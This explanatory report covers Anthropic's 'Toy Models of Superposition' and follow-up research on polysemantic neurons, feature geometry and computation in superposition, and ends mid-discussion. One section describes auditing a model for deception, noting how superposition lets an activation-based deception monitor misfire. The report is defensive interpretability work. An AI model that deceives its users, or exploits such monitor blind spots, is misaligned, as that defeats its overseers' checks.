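# Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" and the shift from neurons to features in circuit analysis

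## Why single neurons were hard to interpret, and what the paper proposed

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, is a paper from the AI company Anthropic in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies what trained neural networks compute by examining their internal parts. Individual neurons are the obvious parts to examine, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed that this happens because a network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, with some interference between those properties. They showed this happening in very small networks trained on artificial data. If it also happens in large networks, studying neurons one at a time will explain only a limited amount of what those networks compute.

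A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of m activations is also a point in an m-dimensional space, the activation space. Between layers, the network multiplies the activations by a matrix of learned numbers, called weights, and then usually applies an activation function to each resulting number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of the activations in a layer that applies such a function. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's snout. A circuit is a small set of connected units that carries out an identifiable computation.

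A word embedding, the vector that stands for a word inside a language model, has no activation function applied to it. Someone could multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by the inverse of M, and the network would compute exactly what it did before. Every coordinate would have changed, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. An activation function prevents this because it acts along particular axes. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis and expect features to have some tendency to line up with them. The layers of neurons in image networks have a privileged basis, as do the MLP layers of a transformer, the design behind modern language models, but the vectors that travel between a transformer's layers do not.

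### Reading a vision network neuron by neuron

The most ambitious test of whether neurons could be interpreted began at OpenAI in 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020). It was the first article in the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill that mostly studied one image classifier, InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space; weights connect features into circuits that people can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. A direction is any weighted combination of a layer's neurons, so the claims did not require each feature to have its own neuron, but in practice the researchers mostly worked with single neurons.

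Their best-supported example is the curve detector, a neuron in an early layer that responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation. Its neighbours respond to the same curve at other orientations, and together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Several came from visual neuroscience. For instance, when the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the next one started. Others rested on the weights, which showed that each detector is built from smaller curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

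Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested one such neuron at length. It fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's response. Strong responses matched the images with curves, while weak responses matched less clearly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% when the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. They attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images, and closer inspection revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, provided stronger evidence for the explanation. The researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1, and the resulting neurons approximated the natural ones across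 a range of curve sizes and orientations.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 conference, Olah reported that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Some of the remaining neurons could not be explained as detectors of a single feature, however long they were studied. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not, because images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic, as opposed to monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature.

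Polysemantic neurons also occur in other layers and in language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows another InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

Neurons with several meanings are a serious problem for circuit analysis. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program and its neurons to the variables. A reader can follow the instructions only after working out what each variable stands for. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and Olah and colleagues pointed out that nobody can consider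 these separately. Voss and colleagues also worried that a feature spread thinly over many neurons might be hidden in the many small weights they left out of their diagrams for practical reasons.

### The superposition hypothesis

One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested where the mixed neurons come from. A layer in the middle of the network contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, with no neuron dedicated to cars. Olah and colleagues reasoned that the network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing could not be a failure to tell them apart. They named this superposition and guessed that it lets the network use fewer neurons, because later layers can still work out which one is present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

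The geometry behind the guess is simple. Suppose each feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value xᵢ of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

To read feature i, a later layer can take the dot product of h with wᵢ. The result is xᵢ plus an error called interference, which is the sum over every other feature j of xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ). Interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular. But an m-dimensional space has room for only m perpendicular directions, so with more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. If wᵢ · wⱼ is 0.1, a fully active feature j makes an absent feature i look one-tenth active.

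Interference is tolerable for two reasons. First, the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large layer can hold a great many features with small overlaps. Second, many features are sparse, meaning they are inactive on most inputs. An inactive feature adds no error, and an activation function can remove the small errors that remain. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use both of these facts, and that a trained network behaves like a noisy version of a larger network with one neuron for each feature.

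An older source for the idea is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016), which examines the embeddings of words with several meanings, such as "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that such a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, with each weight set by the sense's share of the word's occurrences. To test this, they merged random pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, trained embeddings on the altered text, and compared the results with the predicted sums. For GloVe, a standard embedding method, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors (1 would be a perfect match in direction) was 0.91 with up to a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. They then used sparse coding, which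 rewrites vectors as combinations of a few elements from a large learned set, to recover about 2,000 "discourse atoms" that correspond roughly to topics such as clothing or sports matches.

In a revised version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues call this work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of. It dealt with embeddings, which have no privileged basis, so its researchers looked for directions from the start. The circuits researchers reached the same idea by studying neurons that should have had a single clear meaning but did not.

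Neither line of work had settled the matter. Nobody knows the true features of InceptionV1 or a word embedding, so a sparse description of their activations may be a convenient summary rather than the structure the network uses. In September 2022, "Toy Models of Superposition" introduced a trained network that avoids this doubt because its features are known. Elhage and colleagues generated input data in which each coordinate was a feature, then trained the network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and recover them. The trained weights give each feature's direction, so anyone can compute which features overlap. Elhage and colleagues described superposition as the "ground truth" of this model, but wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

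### What a feature is, and how a network might hold it

This report has used "feature" so far without properly defining it. Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had no definition they were confident in, but they considered three.

- **Any function of the input.** This is too permissive. "Cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, and the definition treats them alike.
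- **A property that people can understand.** This is too narrow. AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might rely on some chemical structure for which nobody yet has a concept.
- **A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** The authors wrote the paper with this one in mind, while conceding that it is slightly circular.

This definition is a little odd because it defines features, the proposed alternative to neurons, in terms of neurons in a larger, hypothetical network. It works well for curve detectors, which appear in many vision networks. "Toy Models of Superposition" concedes in a footnote that the definition is unhelpful in the much more common case of features that researchers have seen only in superposition, or merely suspect. The toy networks avoid this problem because the experimenters decide what the features are, which they can't do with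 a real network.

They also set out four properties that a network's representation might have, each stricter than the one before:

1. *Decomposable*: the activations break down into features, and the meaning of each does not depend on the values of the others.
2. *Linear*: each feature has a direction, and the activations are the weighted sum given above.
3. *Free of superposition*: if W is the matrix with the feature directions as its columns, then WᵀW is invertible. With n features in m dimensions this is an n-by-n matrix of rank at most m, so it cannot be invertible once n exceeds m.
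4. *Aligned with neurons*: every feature direction lies along the axis of a single neuron, which presupposes a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread and the two stricter properties to hold only sometimes, but a network can be interpreted one neuron at a time only when all four hold.

Some researchers doubted linearity from early on. Black and colleagues observed that if directions alone carried meaning, scaling up all the activations in a layer should only make everything more intense. In a network with ReLUs, however, scaling pushes some later neurons across their thresholds, which changes the directions further on. When they scaled up the activations in a layer of InceptionV1 for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They took this as a reason to amend the view of features as directions rather than drop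 it, since some directions clearly do carry stable meanings.

The gap between properties 3 and 4 is where people most often go wrong, because it is tempting to treat polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, separate them with a small example. Take two neurons and two features, with feature 1 along the first neuron's axis and feature 2 along the second's. Both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the two directions by 45 degrees. The neurons' values become

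neuron 1 = (x₁ − x₂)/√2  and  neuron 2 = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because there are no more features than dimensions and the two directions are still perpendicular. The features therefore don't interfere with each other, and adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2 returns x₁ exactly. Looking along different axes can separate the features without losing either.

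Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must take part in representing more than one feature. Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for superposition, but the case is stronger in a network like InceptionV1, which has a privileged basis. A ReLU applied after the rotation would set neuron 1 to zero whenever x₂ exceeded x₁, and the two values would no longer be recoverable. Since rotating features away from the neurons can lose information in this way, a network that does it presumably gains something in return, and room for more features is a natural candidate.

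### Why a list of features would matter for safety

Elhage and colleagues also wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users, but they did not know how anyone could show this. Because such a claim covers everything inside the network, checking it requires a complete list of the network's parts. They hoped that a full list of features would meet this need and also help to catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

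"Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledges that the simplest version of this plan, searching the list to show that the model has no feature for deceptive behaviour, does not work. A model that knows much about the world will represent deception for the same reason that it represents cars. The paper instead proposes a subtler claim, that none of the features related to deception takes part in certain specified circuits. This requires both the list of features and an understanding of the connections between them.

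If every feature in a network lines up with a neuron, listing the neurons also lists the features. Superposition rules out this way of listing features and makes cruder checks less reliable. For example, an auditor might flag any activation vector that resembles the vectors from known examples of deception. When unrelated features overlap, a vector can resemble those examples because of a feature that has nothing to do with deception.

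Elhage and colleagues defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets researchers list all the features. Researchers could train networks without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or change the training just enough to make those directions easier to find later. They thought all three approaches were feasible in their toy networks but very difficult in large language models. Training large models without superposition would probably also make them perform much worse, because packing in extra features appears to be so useful.

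## How sparse features share too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress features and recover them, and it is small enough to analyse partly by hand. It tests only the storage of features, while a later variant that has to output their absolute values tests computation.

### The storage model

The input x has n coordinates, one for each feature. Each coordinate is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature is therefore active with probability p = 1 − S, which is the same for every feature in most of the experiments. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which determines how heavily the loss weights an error on that feature.

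The network has one matrix of weights, W, with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. It uses the matrix twice:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i, so the two steps are the weighted sum and the dot-product reading described earlier. The network then adds a learned number for each feature, the bias b, and applies a ReLU. No activation function acts on h itself, so h has no privileged basis and the model is purely about directions. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance and summed over inputs:

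L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear version gives the m most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. They explained why by adapting an older result about linear networks, in which the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

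"Toy Models of Superposition" splits a linear network's loss into two sums. The first, called feature benefit, shrinks as the network represents more features. The second measures interference between features. If the network has m hidden dimensions, the benefit of representing more than m features never outweighs the interference.

The ReLU can remove some of the interference between features. When only feature i is active, the network reconstructs an absent feature j as ReLU(xᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ) + bⱼ), which should equal zero. If the directions wᵢ and wⱼ are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative. The ReLU then outputs exactly zero as long as bⱼ is not positive, so this negative interference causes no error. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it lowers the output for feature j when j is present. Errors return when several features are active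 together, but this is rare when features are sparse.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single dimension. The network could represent both features by setting W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. With no bias, its outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for feature 1 and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for feature 2. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, there are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

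Alternatively, the network could keep feature 1, drop feature 2 and use the bias to predict feature 2's mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of feature 2, which is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7.

| p | Loss from sharing | Loss from keeping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

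Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, so the loss from sharing falls with the square of p, while the loss from dropping a feature falls roughly in proportion to p. Without the ReLU, the weights [1, −1] would give a negative reading of feature 1 whenever feature 2 appeared alone, and even with the best biases the loss would be exactly twice that of dropping a feature, at every value of p. A linear decoder with freely chosen weights does better, but Shi and colleagues note that any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained in this case, whereas for the ReLU decoder the unexplained fraction shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

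This compares only two configurations, but training could produce other weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for every choice of W without biases. He found a third solution, in which both weights are about 1/√2, so the network stores the sum of the features and outputs their average for each one. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime and found it when features are dense and both important. When the features are equally important, its loss is also p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping one feature plus a bias, so the 4/7 threshold doesn't change. He also found that the best weights often differ somewhat from the values used above, so for trained networks 4/7 only approximates the point where sharing begins to give a lower loss.

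### When a feature gets its own dimension

Whether sharing a dimension gives the lowest loss depends on the features' importance as well as their sparsity. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. For p below 4/7, this is lower than the loss from dropping either feature as long as I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and its reciprocal. At p = 0.5 the range is only 0.67 to 1.5. At p = 0.1 it is about 0.06 to 17.5, so very sparse features share a dimension even when one is far more important than the other.

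Elhage and colleagues mapped this out by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The resulting diagram has three regions, in which the network ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension. They called the borders between regions phase changes, using the term loosely for any abrupt change. In their theoretical version, each configuration has its own loss curve, and the best configuration changes where two curves cross. They found a similar pattern with three features in two dimensions.

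Larger networks go through the same stages. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored only the two most important features, at right angles. When features were absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In runs with 20 features in five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last.

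### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study the arrangements themselves, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They expected the number of dimensions per represented feature to fall as features became sparser. It did, but it stuck at 1 and then at 1/2, staying at 1/2 over a wide range. They then worked out how much of a dimension each individual feature gets, a quantity they called its dimensionality:

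Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. For two opposite directions of length 1, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle each direction has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The trained features clustered at a few such fractions:

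| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out to minimise their energy. The resemblance arises because, if every represented direction has length 1 and the biases are zero, the loss from inputs with one active feature depends only on how the directions are spread over a sphere. In a pair, triangle or tetrahedron, all the interference is negative and adds nothing to this part of the loss. Neighbours in a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, which is why networks that store pentagons also learn negative biases.

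The 30-dimensional space splits into small perpendicular subspaces. In each one, the features form a pair, triangle or other shape, and they do not interfere with features in other subspaces. This probably helps the network by limiting how many errors can add up on one feature.

The shapes deform gradually before switching to a different arrangement. Starting from a pentagon with p = 0.05, Elhage and colleagues made one feature progressively rarer, and the other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature not represented. During training, individual features also jumped abruptly from one dimensionality to another, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did.

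### How much depends on the set-up

The basic results are easy to reproduce. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, among others, repeated the main experiments with their own code, based on the description in an early draft. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the first demonstrations, the clustering of dimensionalities and the jumps during training. These replications make it very unlikely that the results came from a bug, but they provide little evidence about other networks because the replicators mostly trained the same model on the same kind of data.

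Redwood's researchers also changed the model, and reported in their comment that the phase diagram looked quite different with different activation functions. Their full paper, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), reports less of a difference. It studied a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features instead of rebuilding its input. The diagram kept the same general shape with squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), though some details depended on the activation function or the model. In the Anthropic model, dimensionality stays near 1/2 across a large region of the diagram, whereas in Redwood's it changes smoothly. And with six features in three dimensions, the Anthropic model could leave the most important feature in superposition, without its own dimension, even when that feature was orders of magnitude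 more important than any other.

Scherlis and colleagues also offered a more general account of why features share dimensions. In their account, each feature can receive between 0 and 1 dimensions, and the total cannot exceed m. The network does best by spreading the dimensions over many features if each additional fraction given to a feature helps less than the one before, and by giving some features a full dimension and the others nothing if each helps more. In their squaring model, sparsity determines which case applies. For feature values spread evenly around zero, their formula puts the change at p = 0.6.

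Opposite pairs in separate subspaces are fairly benign for interpreting neurons, because with the right choice of axes each neuron responds to just two features. In Redwood's model, the features that share dimensions form one large block, so neurons mix many features under any choice of axes.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, as well as the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons and perhaps a link to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes). They were much less sure that the shapes and the jumps during training would carry over.

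More recent work at a larger scale supports that judgement. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the storage model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active on each input. In narrow networks, the features split into a well-represented group and an almost absent one, even though all were statistically identical. As the width m increased, the represented group grew steadily until it included every feature. Throughout, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. Guo and colleagues predicted the size of the represented group and the loss quite accurately by treating interference as random noise, without reference to pentagons or tetrahedra. This suggests that the exact shapes matter little once many features are active at once.

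They also estimated that the width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to np·log(1/p), where np is the average number of active features. Elhage and colleagues had derived the same expression as a lower bound on the width, using results from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. So although a layer has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, for a fixed p the number of features that the network can usefully store grows only in proportion to the width. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 makes features sparser and allows roughly five times as many per dimension.

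### Features that occur together

All of these results assume that features are independent, which is false of real data. For example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs. Elhage and colleagues tested the two extremes in small networks: sets of features that are always active together, and sets in which at most one feature can be active at a time.

Features that always occur together end up perpendicular if there is room. If they pointed in opposite directions, they would partly cancel every time they appeared. If there is no room for right angles, the network places them side by side. If space is tighter still, it merges features a and b into one direction that stores (a + b)/√2 and loses the difference between them. Features that never occur together end up in opposite directions, where they can share a dimension without interfering.

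As features become sparser, networks gradually shift from merging them to representing them in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair were always active together. When p was about 0.25 or higher, the networks merged all three pairs. As p fell from roughly 0.2 to 0.05, they merged two pairs and then only one. Below about 0.05, they kept all six features separate, in a hexagon with partners side by side.

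Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues (2026), which requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to a set accuracy. A merged pair has overlapping directions but fails the second requirement, since nothing can recover a and b separately from their sum. Overlap alone is therefore not evidence that a network has stored the extra features.

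Correlation can also make superposition less troublesome. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. If real networks behave like this, a researcher who looks only at a narrow range of inputs, such as pictures of animals, might see hardly any superposition and could use simpler methods. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this would not be enough for claims about safety, which have to cover every input.

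It is unclear how far this extends to real data, because features that always or never occur together are extreme cases, and most correlations in text or images are weaker. Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others but kept them all independent. They found that the common features took up more space and that full representation then required a wider network.

### Whether a feature is a single direction

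The storage model also assumes that each feature is one number multiplying one direction. The best evidence for this comes from a prediction that could easily have failed. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", and other colleagues had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a small neural network, and could change its moves by editing those activations. But a linear readout, which looks for a single direction per property, failed to distinguish black, white and empty squares. This looked like a clear case of a network using features that were not directions.

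Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", argued that the Othello-playing model might still represent features as directions, but not the features people had looked for. Neel Nanda, who had independently reached the same view, tested it and found such directions. The model plays both sides, and it represents each square as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. Whether a square is black depends on both that label and whose turn it is, and a linear readout can't compute the combination. When Nanda edited the model's representation of the board along the new directions, the model played legal moves for the edited position.

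I see no reason to dismiss this as luck, but it shows how flexible the hypothesis is. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as its features, so when a test fails, researchers can always look for better features. The Othello result was persuasive because that search succeeded and the new directions controlled the model's behaviour.

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues considered a radical alternative in which a network packs two numbers into one. For example, if x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the network could round x down to 0.3 and write y in the decimal places after it, giving 0.352. Both numbers can be recovered, though x only approximately, and neither has its own direction. For dense features, even a crude version of this scheme had a lower error than storing only one of the numbers or their average. They doubted that networks use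 the scheme much, because it needs sharp steps that are probably hard to learn, takes up many neurons, and requires the network to unpack the numbers before doing ordinary linear computation with them. They acknowledged that part of this reasoning was intuition.

Circles are a more serious challenge because researchers have found them in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (first released in 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that do not break down into separate one-dimensional ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that does sparse coding on activations, and grouped the directions it found into clusters. Some clusters formed circles. They then studied modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around, as when counting days past the end of a week. Moving the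 model's activations around the circle changed its answers in the predicted way, so the model was using the circle to compute.

A network can represent the days of the week on a circle by placing day k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). This takes two directions, and neither coordinate means much without the other. Describing the days as seven separate features, pointing about 51 degrees apart, leaves out their order. That order makes the arithmetic easy, because adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day. Nothing in the storage model would put Tuesday next to Wednesday. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more generally that the relative positions of feature directions carry information that superposition does not explain, and that explaining it may take additional concepts or a new theory.

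As the revised title of the paper by Engels and colleagues indicates, circular features contradict the assumption that every feature has just one dimension. They are still linear in the sense that a circle lies in a plane, and the network can add that plane's contribution to those of other features. For circuit analysis, the choice between one-dimensional and multidimensional features is partly a question of which description is more useful, and sometimes both fit. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its position in a document in a way that can be described either as a family of separate features or as a single curve.

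## How networks compute with shared neurons and weights

The storage model has no neurons in its hidden layer. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, so that h = ReLU(Wx) and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), and trained the new network on the same kind of data. The added ReLU gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, so each entry of W now describes how strongly one feature drives one neuron.

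"Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks with 10 features of decreasing importance and 5 neurons. Networks this small often settled on poor solutions, so each network shown is the one with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained. Features lined up with neurons. When features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became sparser, neurons represented more of them, and some networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. InceptionV1 has the same mixture, which would explain why interpreting it neuron by neuron worked for some neurons and failed for others.

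However, Elhage and colleagues admitted a serious flaw in this model. The network only has to reproduce its input, and a ReLU in the hidden layer doesn't help it do so. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where a ReLU leaves them unchanged. Without biases, a network with enough features gets the same effect by averaging over many of them. The ReLU matters only when the network can't avoid it, which is one reason they kept the networks so small.

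### Absolute values with too few neurons

Their next model needs the hidden ReLU. Inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each feature. The weights into and out of the hidden layer are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)  and  y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, with one handling positive inputs and the other negative inputs. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

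Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features at two neurons each. With dense features, each neuron again represented one feature. With sparse enough features, the networks represented more features than they had neurons and still approximated the absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that most activate such a neuron would think it had a single meaning. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

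To see how the sharing works, they traced the weights of one network that used only a little superposition. Suppose a neuron handles positive values of feature a and negative values of feature b. With input weights [1, −1] and output weights [1, 1], each feature would show up at full strength in the other's output. The trained network instead used input weights of about [2, −1/2] and output weights of about [1/2, 2]:

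| Input | Neuron's value | Added to output a | Added to output b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Both correct outputs are still 1, but b now adds only 1/4 to a's output, while a adds 4 to b's. A second neuron corrects the larger error by strongly inhibiting b's output when a is present. This pushes the total below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. If b is also present, its output may be wrong, but the two rarely occur together when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues called this pattern asymmetric superposition with inhibition. It accounted for most of the sharing in that network, though they could explain a few small remaining weights only tentatively.

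The experiment shows that training can produce neurons that compute parts of several functions at once, but not how much computation the network gains from this. Elhage and colleagues noted that a lower loss at higher sparsity wouldn't measure that gain, because making features sparser also changes the task. The model also has an easier task than a layer in a real network, since its inputs and outputs each have their own coordinate and only the hidden layer has fewer neurons than features.

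### Storing features is cheaper than computing them

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, wrote that the 2022 models involve "almost no computation". Computing an absolute value involves only one feature, whereas a circuit usually has to combine several. Hänni and colleagues studied the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious network uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

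Their network needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of a particular pair, a later layer averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other active features also set off some of these neurons, but only a small share if features are sparse, so the average stays close to the right answer. Even when the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as √m, where m is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that one bound, for inputs not in superposition, contains (log m)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

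Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a minimum for the number of neurons needed to compute features in superposition. If the number of features active at once stays fixed, a layer can store m′ features in a number of dimensions proportional to log m′, but computing them takes more. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. There are at least m′! such lists, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold about m′ log m′ bits. A network with n neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision holds about n² bits, so n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Leaving out constants, a million ANDs need about 4,500 neurons per layer, while storing their results takes about 20 dimensions. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes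 close to this minimum.

This limits how large a network a smaller one can imitate. If storage were the only constraint, the imitated network could be exponentially larger, but under these assumptions n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. That is still far more than n, so the result is compatible with the absolute-value experiment. The result does not test that experiment, because it concerns Boolean functions and leaves out the constants that would matter for 100 features and 40 neurons. The bound also does not apply to every individual task. Shi and colleagues note that the all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues is smaller than the bound would suggest, because it always computes the same fixed set of ANDs.

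The required width also depends on how success is defined. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a stored vector must be for a single layer to read every pairwise AND from it, when k of m features are active and each AND has its own output unit. When k is very small compared with m, the required width ranges from about 2k log m to 16k log m. The lowest figure applies when all outputs need only be very likely to be correct and the best bias can be chosen. The highest applies when the expected number of errors must vanish and the bias is fixed at the midpoint.

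None of these constructions shows what training produces. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small trained networks. But Hänni and colleagues proved that wide networks with random weights already make every pairwise AND readable from their neurons. So being able to read an AND from a trained network doesn't show that the network learned to compute it, or that later layers use it.

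### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues offered what looked like a cleaner trained example. They trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.083 per active feature, and their network's loss was lower.

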